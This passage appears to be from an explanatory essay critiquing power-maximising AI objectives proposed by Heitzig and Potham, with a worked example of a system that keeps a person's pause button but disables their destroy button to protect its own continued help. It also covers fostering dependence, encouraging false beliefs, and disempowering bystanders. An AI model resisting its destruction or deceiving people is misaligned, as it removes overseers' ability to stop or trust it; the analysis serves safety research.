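A system that maximises only the first column has no reason to prefer teaching to dependence, and would probably choose whichever is quicker. Heitzig and Potham suggest discouraging dependence by making the system assume that it might fail or start working against people. This helps, but a small chance of failure lowers any one score only slightly. If the assistant has a 10% chance of breaking down before it opens the door, the person's score falls from 4.09 to 3.80 bits. The effect is larger over a long period if the breakdown is permanent, because the person's score then stays at zero.

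Dependence also gives the system a reason to protect itself, since the help it provides counts as part of people's power. In one of Heitzig and Potham's models, the system controls whether a person has a button to pause it and another to destroy it. The person has 100 bits of power with the system's help and 90 without. With a discount of 1% per step, the system enables the pause button if the person's chance of using it at each step is below about 1 in 11, but disables the destroy button unless the person is very unlikely to use it, because destroying the system would end its help permanently.

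The system might also encourage false beliefs about how others will behave. Heitzig and Potham describe situations where everyone would attain more of their goals if they held such beliefs. They say it isn't clear whether this effect is undesirable, because it would happen only when total power rises. That puts too much trust in the score, because a person who succeeds by being deceived has less control over what they do next, like the driver who can't find the way without directions.

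Helping one person can also harm another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested AI assistants in simulated grid worlds shared by a user and a bystander. The bystander lost power in 27% to 96% of the computer-generated worlds, depending on the assistant's objective and capability. Heitzig and Potham's full measure includes everyone and gives the most weight to those with the least power. Even at a moderate setting, if two people have 1 bit of power each, no gain for one can justify taking away the other's last bit.
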